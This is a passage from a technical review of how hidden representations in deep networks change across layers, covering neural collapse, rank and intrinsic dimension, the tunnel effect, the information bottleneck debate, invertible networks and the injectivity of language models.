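One of He and Su's networks had 20 layers and was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels and a single colour channel. It classified all the training images correctly, and D fell in very nearly equal steps, but its accuracy on new images was 23.85%, where guessing gives 10%. The separately trained version, whose steps were less even, did worse, at 19.67%. Still, a low NC1 on training data does not guarantee that a network has learned what cats have in common. NC1 on held-out images is a better test. To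 show whether new images land near the training images, it should use class means from the training set.

There is also evidence that detail within a class is useful. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that separating classes too strongly can lead to overfitting, because features that generalise well require the classes to remain partly entangled.

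Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, tested a related idea on more than 500 convolutional networks. Some of these learned to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad classes, such as flowers, without subclass labels such as orchid or rose. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured how well the hidden layers still distinguished the subclasses, and how much the hidden vectors varied within a broad class compared with the whole dataset. Networks that preserved more of these differences tended to have higher test accuracy. For the networks trained on broad classes, these measures had rank correlations with accuracy of 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for a leading alternative, measures based on how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights.

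This result is compatible with the gains from tightening classes, because the two studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues penalised spread in the final hidden vectors, whereas Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer searched all layers for the units or layers that varied most within a class. In one set of networks, the variation of a single unit per class predicted test accuracy well. An average over thousands of units, such as W, could fall while those few units kept their variation. Detail can therefore help in the hidden layers even if the last one benefits from tight classes, and it may matter more on unfamiliar data.

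Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also tracked their measures across layers. All of them tended to rise with depth, but the two based on variance dropped sharply in the last hidden layer, where the network groups each class tightly for the final decision. The two measures of subclass separation did not show this drop because they compare distances within a single broad class. For example, the flowers had moved closer together, but orchids and roses still formed separate clusters at that smaller scale.

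## Rank and dimension across layers, and the cost on unfamiliar data

Variance measures how far hidden vectors spread, but not in how many directions. Rank and dimension count the directions.

### Three ways to count directions

Put the hidden vectors of N inputs into a matrix, one row per input, and subtract the mean vector from every row. The singular values of this matrix, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, describe the spread along a set of perpendicular directions, widest first. The variance along direction i is sᵢ²/N. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, but even a little noise makes all of them positive. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values that satisfy

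sᵢ ≥ ε · s₁

for a small cutoff ε. The effective rank asks instead how many directions make up nearly all of the total. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, define it as the smallest k for which

(s₁ + … + s_k) / (s₁ + … + s_n) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.01

Suppose a layer has singular values 10, 5, 2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02, which total 17.32. The first three make up 98.2% of the total and the first four 99.3%, so the effective rank is 4. With ε = 0.001, the numerical rank is 6 because all six values exceed 0.01, which is 0.001 times the largest. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) applies the same relative cutoff to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the squares: 100, 25, 4, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0004. Only three of these exceed 0.1, so the numerical rank is 3. Ranks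 from different studies are comparable only if the matrix and the cutoff match.

Multiplying all the hidden vectors by the same number changes V but leaves these counts the same, which is the main advantage of rank over variance.

However, rank does not show what information the directions carry. The earlier layer, for example, has one unit for brightness (variance 100) and one for the label (variance 1), so its numerical rank is 2 by the covariance rule. Deleting either unit lowers the rank to 1, but only deleting the label unit removes the label. If brightness had a variance of 10,000, the label would fall below the cutoff and the rank would be 1 even with both units present, although every label could still be read.

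Gulcehre and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that learn to play Atari games from recorded play. When they tested one algorithm with a few learning rates, networks with a higher effective rank in the last hidden layer played better. The relationship disappeared, and almost reversed, when they included more kinds of model and a wider range of settings. Some changes, such as a different activation function, could raise the rank without improving play.

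Both kinds of rank count straight directions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a surface that may be curved. A spiral staircase's handrail extends in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance along the rail is enough to locate any point on it.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimate this dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, μ exceeds 2 with probability 2^(−d), where d is the dimension. That is half the time on a line, a quarter of the time on a plane and about once in a thousand in ten dimensions. The most likely dimension given N points is

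d = N / Σ ln μ

The estimate tends to be too low when the true dimension is above about 20.

### Why rank cannot rise, and why its measured value can

A linear layer without biases multiplies its input by a weight matrix. If the first layer's matrix B has rank 3, all its outputs lie in a three-dimensional space. The next matrix, A, can rotate, stretch or flatten that space but cannot add a fourth direction, so

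rank(AB) ≤ min(rank A, rank B)

This rule holds for the exact rank but not for the numerical rank. In the example above, a linear layer that multiplies the fourth direction by 10 raises its singular value from 0.2 to 2, which increases the numerical rank from 3 to 4.

Nonlinear layers can raise the exact rank of a set of hidden vectors. Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 reach two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1. The hidden vectors are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the rank rises from 1 to 2. But these vectors lie on a bent line, so their intrinsic dimension is still 1.

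Feng and colleagues proved a theorem about this second kind of count. The Jacobian of a network at an input is the matrix of slopes that shows how a small change in each input number changes each activation. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of several layers is the product of the layers' own Jacobians, so its rank cannot rise with depth. If every layer is smooth almost everywhere and the inputs lie on a surface, the dimension of the surface of hidden vectors cannot rise either. This dimension may stay constant, and the theorem does not limit the number of straight directions the hidden vectors span.

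They also measured rank across the layers of six networks trained on ImageNet, including residual networks and transformers. The full Jacobian was too large to compute, so they used only the part for a central patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The numerical rank of this part fell through the layers in all six networks.

Uneven stretching alone can lower numerical rank. Feng and colleagues found that numerical rank fell exponentially in a linear network of 50 random layers with 1,000 units each. A random square matrix almost always has an exact inverse, so in exact arithmetic this network loses no information. But each layer stretches some directions more than others. By their formula, the 501st direction shrinks to about 0.7 of its size per layer relative to the largest, which compounds to a factor of more than ten million over 50 layers. Everett finds that, besides shortcuts, a second weight matrix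 and a wider layer between the two matrices also slow the loss of rank in modern network blocks.

The ImageNet networks needed only a small share of the directions in their last hidden layer for classification. When Feng and colleagues kept only the directions with the most variance, a 50-layer residual network needed 131 of its 2,048 to preserve 95% of its accuracy. That is far fewer than the 999 needed to set 1,000 class means at equal angles, so some class scores depend on others. For example, the network's score for "hamster" was almost exactly a weighted sum of its scores for broccoli, guinea pig, mousetrap, weasel and Angora rabbit, with broccoli weighted most. Feng and colleagues suspect that such dependencies hurt performance on unfamiliar images, but they did not test this.

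Theory suggests that extreme depth can push the rank down to 1. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, studied very deep networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The best solutions have a layer whose hidden vectors lie almost along one line. Convergence is slow, since halving Jacot's bound on the ratio of the second singular value to the first takes sixteen times as many layers. Such a network can still fit every training example by placing the inputs at different points on the line and mapping each point to its label, but its predictions suffer on new inputs if the true rule depends on more than one coordinate. Jacot's results suggest that networks of moderate depth can recover the right rank, and that more data widens the range of depths where this works.

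### A dimension that rises and then falls

Ansuini and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven classes. The measured dimension rose in the early layers, reached 100 to 120 in most networks about a fifth to two fifths of the way through, and then fell. Feng and colleagues' theorem rules out such a rise in the true dimension.

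This probably happens because the estimate depends on scale. If a thousand points are spread evenly over a strip 1,000 units long and 0.01 wide, neighbouring points are about one unit apart, so the width hardly affects their distances and the estimate is close to 1. If a layer then shrinks the length to 0.01, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2, even though the layer has created no new dimension and V has fallen enormously. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation for rising estimates near the input.

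Ansuini and colleagues tested this by adding a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the dataset in one direction and lowered its estimated dimension from about 13 to 3. A small network trained on the altered images still reached about 98% accuracy. The estimated dimension of its representations rose in the early layers before falling, whereas a network trained on the original images showed no initial rise. The early layers had apparently removed the brightness differences that hid the other dimensions.

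The later fall in intrinsic dimension depends on what the network learns. In an untrained network the dimension stayed nearly flat, and in one that memorised random labels it grew in the second half. The number of linear directions needed to cover 90% of the variance did not show the effect of training, since it followed much the same curve before and after. In the last hidden layer of one trained network, that number was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18.

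Among the 14 networks, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new ImageNet photographs. The dimension ranged from about 12 to 25, and its correlation with the error rate was 0.94. The networks also differed in design and size, so this does not show that reducing the dimension improves accuracy. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also links compression to good performance on new data. It reports that a form of effective rank that accounts for the size of the weights fell sharply during training, and fell further in wider or deeper networks. However, both studies tested the networks on the same kinds of images they had learned from.

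### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues tested whether compression also helps with other images. They trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer, plain convolutional networks (VGG) and residual networks (ResNet). The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10. They trained a linear probe on each layer and found the first layer where the probe's accuracy reached 95% or 98% of the whole network's.

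| Network | Training data | Layer at 95% | Layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. In the tunnels of the fully connected and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. Representations within each class moved closer together while the class means moved apart, so NC1 would have fallen too. The residual network's rank was higher and less regular, with a spike at layer 29. In the VGG network, the rank of the deep layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps.

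Adding layers to the fully connected network made the tunnel longer, but it still started at the fourth layer. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel. Its weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their initial values greatly reduced the network's accuracy. So these layers affect the network's output, even though probe accuracy hardly improves from one layer to the next.

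To test the networks on unfamiliar data, Masarczyk and colleagues kept the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, these probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. Their accuracy fell through the tunnel, along with the numerical rank. The same happened with other image datasets, though the drop was smallest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

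The result fits with collapse. Once a layer maps every cat to the same point, a probe on that layer can't tell breeds apart. The evidence that falling rank causes the worse performance on unfamiliar data is only correlational, because rank, within-class variance and depth all change together in the tunnel.

In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which reduced its accuracy on the first five from 92% to 51%. They then trained a new linear classifier for the first five classes, which reached 74.4% accuracy on the extractor's output but only 56.1% on the tunnel's. The extractor had kept much information about the first task that a linear classifier could no longer use after the tunnel.

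### Conditions that weaken the tunnel

All these networks were trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224, and tested each on eight other datasets. For each dataset, they divided the accuracy of a probe on the last hidden layer by the accuracy of a probe on the best layer, and called the result the percentage of performance retained. Because the best layer is chosen after the probes are tested, this percentage cannot exceed 100%, and chance differences between layers lower it slightly.

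On average, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and four retained at least 95%. The comparisons of single changes gave these averages:

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding randomly cropped and flipped training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Increasing VGG depth from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Removing two early layers that shrink the image | 64.9% | 84.4% |

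The number of classes had the strongest influence on this measure. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 to 100 classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images per class made little difference. This suggests that a network keeps more detail when it is trained to make more distinctions. Higher resolution had a small effect on the percentage retained, but it clearly improved a score that combined accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

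Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two 50-layer residual networks had a weak one. They revised the hypothesis to say that more diverse training data makes the extractor longer, and that with enough diversity there is no tunnel.

They also repeated the two-task experiment with a residual network and 50 ImageNet classes per task, and got the opposite result. At the lower resolution, retraining for the first task restored accuracy to 51.4% with the tunnel and 45.6% without it. The tunnel layers held something useful for the old task, so a layer that counts as part of the tunnel on one dataset is not always safe to remove.

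### Classifiers on intermediate layers

Unfamiliar data can also contain the same classes under different conditions. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, took trained networks, left their weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They tested four kinds of shift:

- a changed relation between colour and label, in coloured MNIST digits
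- a changed mix of groups, as in portraits where blond men are rare (CelebA) or photographs of birds (Waterbirds)
- added noise, in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
- a different visual style, such as silhouettes of ImageNet objects

In one set of tests, the classifiers learned from shifted examples. With all the available examples, the best earlier layer of a residual network beat the last hidden layer by 16.8 percentage points on the coloured digits, 6.3 on noisy CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on noisy CIFAR-100. In vision transformers, the differences on the same three datasets were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. No validation images remained in this test, so Uselis and Oh picked the best layer after seeing the results, which slightly favours the earlier layers.

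Earlier layers often had a larger advantage when shifted examples were scarce. With at most 3% of those examples, they gained 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27 on MultiCelebA, a harder version of CelebA with several misleading features. These gains are for the group on which the classifier did worst.

In the other tests, the classifiers learned only from the original training data, and shifted examples served only to choose the layer. Accuracy on the worst group was:

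| Dataset | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

For noise and changes of style, the gains were at most about five points. The best layer also differed between datasets, so the method still needs some labelled examples of the shift expected in use.

The Waterbirds results show that a classifier can perform poorly on the last hidden layer even when that layer still holds the information it needs. Classifiers trained on many shifted examples reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group from the last hidden layer and 94.0% from the layer before it. Classifiers trained only on the original data reached 79.4% and 86.7%. The last-layer classifier trained on the original data had learned to rely on the wrong part of the information.

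Uselis and Oh attribute this to earlier layers being less sensitive to the shift. For each group, they divided the average squared distance between training and test images by that among the training images. In the last hidden layer, this ratio was furthest from 1 for rare groups. But it can also rise because a rare group's training images have drawn together, which shrinks the denominator. The measurement does not distinguish this from movement of the test images.

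### Choosing a layer by accuracy and collapse

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose a layer without using any unfamiliar examples. For each layer, they compute the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule and the within-class share of the variance, W/V. They take the most accurate layer whose W/V is above 0.2, or two neighbouring layers if the value is very close to 0.2.

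Both conditions are necessary. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the tightened layer has perfect accuracy, but its W/V of 0.04 is below the cutoff of 0.2, so it counts as collapsed. The merged layer has a W/V of 0.998 but fails on accuracy. The early layer meets both conditions, with a W/V of 0.81 and every label correct. Like the trace ratio, W/V counts all variation within a class. The cutoff is a convention.

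Jimenez and Katzfuss then describe each class in the chosen layer by a Gaussian distribution and flag images that fit none of them. They trained a 16-layer VGG network on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and tested whether it could recognise pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. Their score is the probability that a random picture of clothing looks less familiar than a random digit. It rose from 0.93 in the last hidden layer to 1.0 in the chosen one. For an 18-layer residual network, it was 0.99 in both layers. Clothing is easy to tell from digits, so this test doesn't show how well the method handles subtler differences.

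On CIFAR-10, a network that used the chosen layer was slightly less accurate than the original (95.8% against 96.0%), but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 2.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Jimenez and Katzfuss also replaced the final classifier with one that accounts for uncertainty in its own weights, so some of the improvement may come from that change. Running the new classifier on the last hidden layer would show how much.

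## When shrinking variation is a loss of information

Information theory defines directly what a layer can lose. The definition starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable X in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x

Four equally likely photographs have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. The mutual information between X and a hidden vector T is the part of this uncertainty that T removes,

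I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know T.

The amount of information a layer keeps about its input, like variance, doesn't show which features it has kept. Suppose photographs A and B show cats, C and D show dogs, and all four are equally likely. If a layer gives A and B the same hidden vector and keeps C and D distinct, one bit of uncertainty about the photograph remains in half of all cases, so I(X;T) is 1.5 bits. The vector still carries the full 1 bit of information about the label. If the layer merges A with C instead, I(X;T) is again 1.5 bits, but the vector carries only 0.5 bits about the label.

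Each layer of a feedforward network computes its activations from the layer below and nothing else. By the data processing inequality, such a chain can lose information but never gain it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write this for successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on, with Y as the label:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

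A later layer cannot restore information that an earlier layer has lost. An invertible layer loses no information, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. For example, dividing every activation by 31.6 shrinks V by a factor of about 1,000 but leaves both kinds of information unchanged.

### Why mutual information hardly changes without noise

In a network without noise, the two sides are often equal. For a finite dataset, I(X;T) equals H(X) whenever each input maps to a different hidden vector, however small the differences between inputs are. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, this happens for almost every choice of weights, even if the deeper layers have fewer units. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite.

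Itoh's untrained step networks show how little mutual information can reveal. The 60,000 training images have an entropy of 15.9 bits. After fifteen hidden layers, accuracy is at chance, but almost certainly no two images share a vector, so the mutual information between images and vectors is still 15.9 bits. The vectors also retain all the label information, about 3.3 bits, because a vector that identifies its image also identifies the image's label.

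ReLU, unlike tanh, can map different inputs to the same output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a ReLU layer without biases must do this for some pair of inputs if it has fewer than twice as many units as input numbers. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) shows that twice as many can be enough, using a layer that outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input number x. Subtracting the second output from the first gives back x. A layer with random weights needs to be wider. These results cover every possible input, so a narrower layer may still give each image in a particular dataset a different output.

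To get a finite number that changes, many researchers sort each unit's activations into bins and calculate the mutual information from the bin numbers. The result depends on the bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a unit the activations −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each activation lands in a different bin and the estimate is 2 bits. Dividing the activations by 31.6 gives about −0.028, −0.009, 0.009 and 0.028, which fall into only two bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. With bins of width 0.01, the estimate would be 2 bits again.

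### The Gaussian case with noise

Noise gives differences between activations a scale. Suppose a unit's activation has a Gaussian distribution with variance v, and independent Gaussian noise of variance s² is added before anything reads it. A Gaussian variable of variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²) (the continuous version of entropy, which can be negative). The noisy activation has variance v + s², of which s² remains if we know the original activation. Subtracting the two entropies gives

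I = ½ log₂(1 + v/s²)

The order in which shrinking and noise occur makes all the difference:

| Case | Activation variance | Noise variance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.01 | 3.33 bits |
| Shrunk, then noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 bits |
| Noise, then shrunk | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 3.33 bits |

Falling variance therefore costs information if noise of a fixed size enters after the shrinking. If the noise shrinks too, the loss disappears.

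Even with fixed noise, V alone does not set the information carried by a whole layer. If the layer's activations are jointly Gaussian and its units receive independent noise, the total is

I = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + λᵢ/s²)

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. With s² = 0.01, two directions of variance 1 carry 6.66 bits, whereas variances of 1.99 and 0.01 carry only 4.32 bits, although V is the same. Because of the logarithm, spreading variance over many directions preserves more information than concentrating it in one.

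A layer can also lose most of its information about the input without losing any about the label. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for brightness and one for the label, the brightness unit (variance 100) carries 6.64 bits and the label unit carries 1 bit, assuming the same noise and Gaussian brightness. Deleting the brightness unit removes 87% of the layer's information about the photograph but none of its information about the label.

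### The information bottleneck dispute

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used binned information to explain why deep learning works. They built on the information bottleneck principle, which describes a good representation as one that minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

where β sets how much label information is worth relative to compression. Their main example was a tanh network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary numbers, and its label had two values. They sorted activations into 30 bins and followed both kinds of information through training, with 50 random starts.

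Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. The second phase began after about 350 passes, when the random fluctuations of the gradients grew larger than their average. They argued that these fluctuations make the weights follow a random walk that erases irrelevant detail, and that this compression is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label.

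Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed the whole account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an update of a 2018 conference paper. They reproduced the compression with tanh units, but it disappeared when they switched to ReLU units and 100 bins. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different method to estimate the information.

They traced the effect to the shape of tanh, using a single unit that computes tanh(wx) from a Gaussian input x of variance 1. With 30 bins, a weight w of 1 puts about 9% of inputs in the two outermost bins, and a weight of 100 puts almost 99% there. As the weight grows, the information estimated from the bins first rises and then falls towards 1 bit, which is the information in the sign of x. Yet tanh never gives two different inputs the same output. With a ReLU unit, half of the inputs stay in the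 bin at zero while the rest spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

Experiments also contradicted the other two claims. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the random fluctuations, produced comparable compression in tanh networks. Some tanh networks compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks did well on new data without compressing. Saxe and colleagues did find one kind of compression in a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, although total information about the input did not fall. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

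According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), proponents of the theory replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapt to the activations and found compression with several activation functions that have no upper limit. Individual ReLU networks sometimes showed compression, but their average over 50 initializations had no clear phases.

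Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network instead of the estimator. They added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, which makes the mutual information finite and gives it a practical meaning. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A convolutional network made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images with no noise or with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, about 51 at 0.1, and about 2,200 at 0.5.

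One of their examples has a single noisy tanh unit and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. As the weight grows during training, the four outputs first move apart. Then the outputs for −1 and 1 join the output for −3, one after the other, at the flat lower end of the tanh curve. Four distinguishable outputs carry 2 bits, which falls to 1.5 bits when two merge and 0.81 bits when three merge. With much larger noise, the three outputs of the first class are never distinguishable, so information only rises as the classes separate. The same movement of hidden vectors can count as compression or as a gain in information, depending on the noise level.

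In the larger tanh network from the original study, information about the input also fell when hidden vectors of the same class clustered together. The binned estimate of information followed this clustering even in networks without noise, where the true mutual information could not change. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore measured a real change in the geometry of the hidden vectors rather than in mutual information.

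A network can classify well without such clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used a penalty to keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, which prevented tight clusters and almost all compression. This network reached 98% test accuracy, against 97% for the network that compressed. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) examined networks with binary activations, for which mutual information can be estimated reliably in some layers, and also concluded that compression does not necessarily mean better performance on new data.

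### Within-class variance as a limit on surplus information

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turned the clustering account into a formula. They divide the hidden vectors by the length of the longest one and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each unit. For the resulting noisy vector Z, they prove that

I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) ≤ (within-class variance) / (2σ²)

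The left side is the surplus information, which describes the input but not its label. The variance is summed over the units, and the result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The bound resembles the Gaussian formula because ½ ln(1 + v/s²) is at most v/(2s²), and the two are close when the variance is small compared with the noise.

In the earlier example of four cats and four dogs, telling the four animals of one class apart takes 2 bits. With σ = 0.1, the bound for the early layer is 10.5 bits, which is uninformative because only 2 bits are available. In the tightened layer, where each animal sits at a tenth of its former distance from its class mean, the bound is 0.22 bits, so the noise hides nearly all the differences between one cat and another. Without noise, all eight animals would still be distinguishable.

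Sakamoto and Sato also explain why compression can come late. A network can fit its training labels long before neural collapse has drawn the examples of each class together, and the delay depends on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. That would produce a late compression phase without the random walk that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed. But the bound concerns the variance over all possible inputs, so collapse on the training images is enough only if it carries over to new images.

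### An image classifier that discards nothing until the end

If compression were necessary for good classification, a network that kept everything would perform badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one to find out. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

new a = b, new b = a + F(b)

where F is a small stack of ordinary convolutional layers. The input can be recovered as b = new a and a = new b − F(new a). This works even if F itself merges inputs. If a = 3, b = 5 and F(b) = ReLU(b − 4), the block outputs (5, 4). Reversing it gives b = 5 and a = 4 − 1 = 3. Where an ordinary network would shrink the image, i-RevNet rearranges neighbouring pixels into extra channels, so the number of values stays the same.

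Only the last step discards information, when the network averages over positions in the image and computes the class scores. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Network | Error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 50-layer residual network | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, a partly reversible network | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, version with constant width | 26.7% | 29 million |

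Keeping all the information lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the number of parameters was about the same, and did not lower it when the network was much larger. Jacobsen and colleagues had not searched widely for the best settings, so the gap could probably be narrowed. The classes still contracted and separated from layer to layer, which shows that this kind of smoothing does not require losing information.

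However, the inverse is sensitive to errors, because the network shrinks some small changes to an image far more than others. The inverse has to magnify those changes again, along with any error in the same directions. Rounding errors did not noticeably harm i-RevNet's reconstructions. But *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows that common invertible designs can magnify errors so strongly that the network is no longer invertible on a computer.

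### Different texts, different hidden states

Language models have no such built-in inverse, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they almost never give two different texts the same hidden vector at the last token. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, with smooth activation functions and texts up to some maximum length. With probability one over the random starting weights, no two different texts share this vector, either before training or after any finite number of gradient steps.

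The proof takes two texts and treats the difference between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function belongs to a class of smooth functions that are zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one. A gradient step can bend and stretch a region of weights, but it does not flatten a region with volume into one without, so the trained weights fall outside the set too. The argument does not cover ReLU and step units, which are not smooth enough.

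Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. They then extended the ten texts with the closest vectors with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the first test grew from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.62 in the last.

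That growth occurs partly because the vectors get longer. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured similar distances in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found that they grew mainly for this reason. Relative to the average vector length, the distances stayed roughly stable across layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues used the result to build an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from one layer's hidden vectors. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds for trying tokens in random order.

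SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the text from that vector to future work.

### The limits of precision

These results assume real numbers with unlimited digits. SIPIT is guaranteed to identify the correct token if the error in the hidden vector is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens. A larger error can make it impossible to tell which token was there.

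Von Strauss tested this by rounding the hidden vectors of up to 100,000 texts. No vectors coincided at the models' usual 16-bit precision or at 8 bits, but some did at 4 bits, mostly in deep layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found that no vectors coincided in models with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights is less likely to make vectors coincide because it produces a slightly different network, whereas rounding the hidden vectors merges those that lie close together.

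Even at ordinary precision, rounding can erase the difference between some texts. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if two sequences differ only in that one repeats the last token, their final vectors get ever closer as the sequences get longer. At some length the difference is too small for the computer to represent. The vectors are still distinct in exact arithmetic, so this does not contradict the theorem.

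Rounding also affects which kind of variance matters. Computers usually store numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so larger numbers have larger rounding errors. Suppose one unit outputs 1 and 1.001 for two inputs, and another outputs 0.001 and 0.002. Both have the same variance across the inputs. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the first unit's outputs both round to 1, while the second unit's remain distinct. Shrinking all activations together is harmless until they become too small to store, but smoothing them towards a large shared value can erase the differences between inputs. The normalised variance 1 − c captures this distinction, but V does not.

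### Information that a later layer can use

Even an intact difference may be useless to the layer or classifier that receives it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are of little use to someone who cannot decrypt them. Their alternative first fixes a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information about Y in a hidden vector T is then

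I_𝒱(T → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|T)

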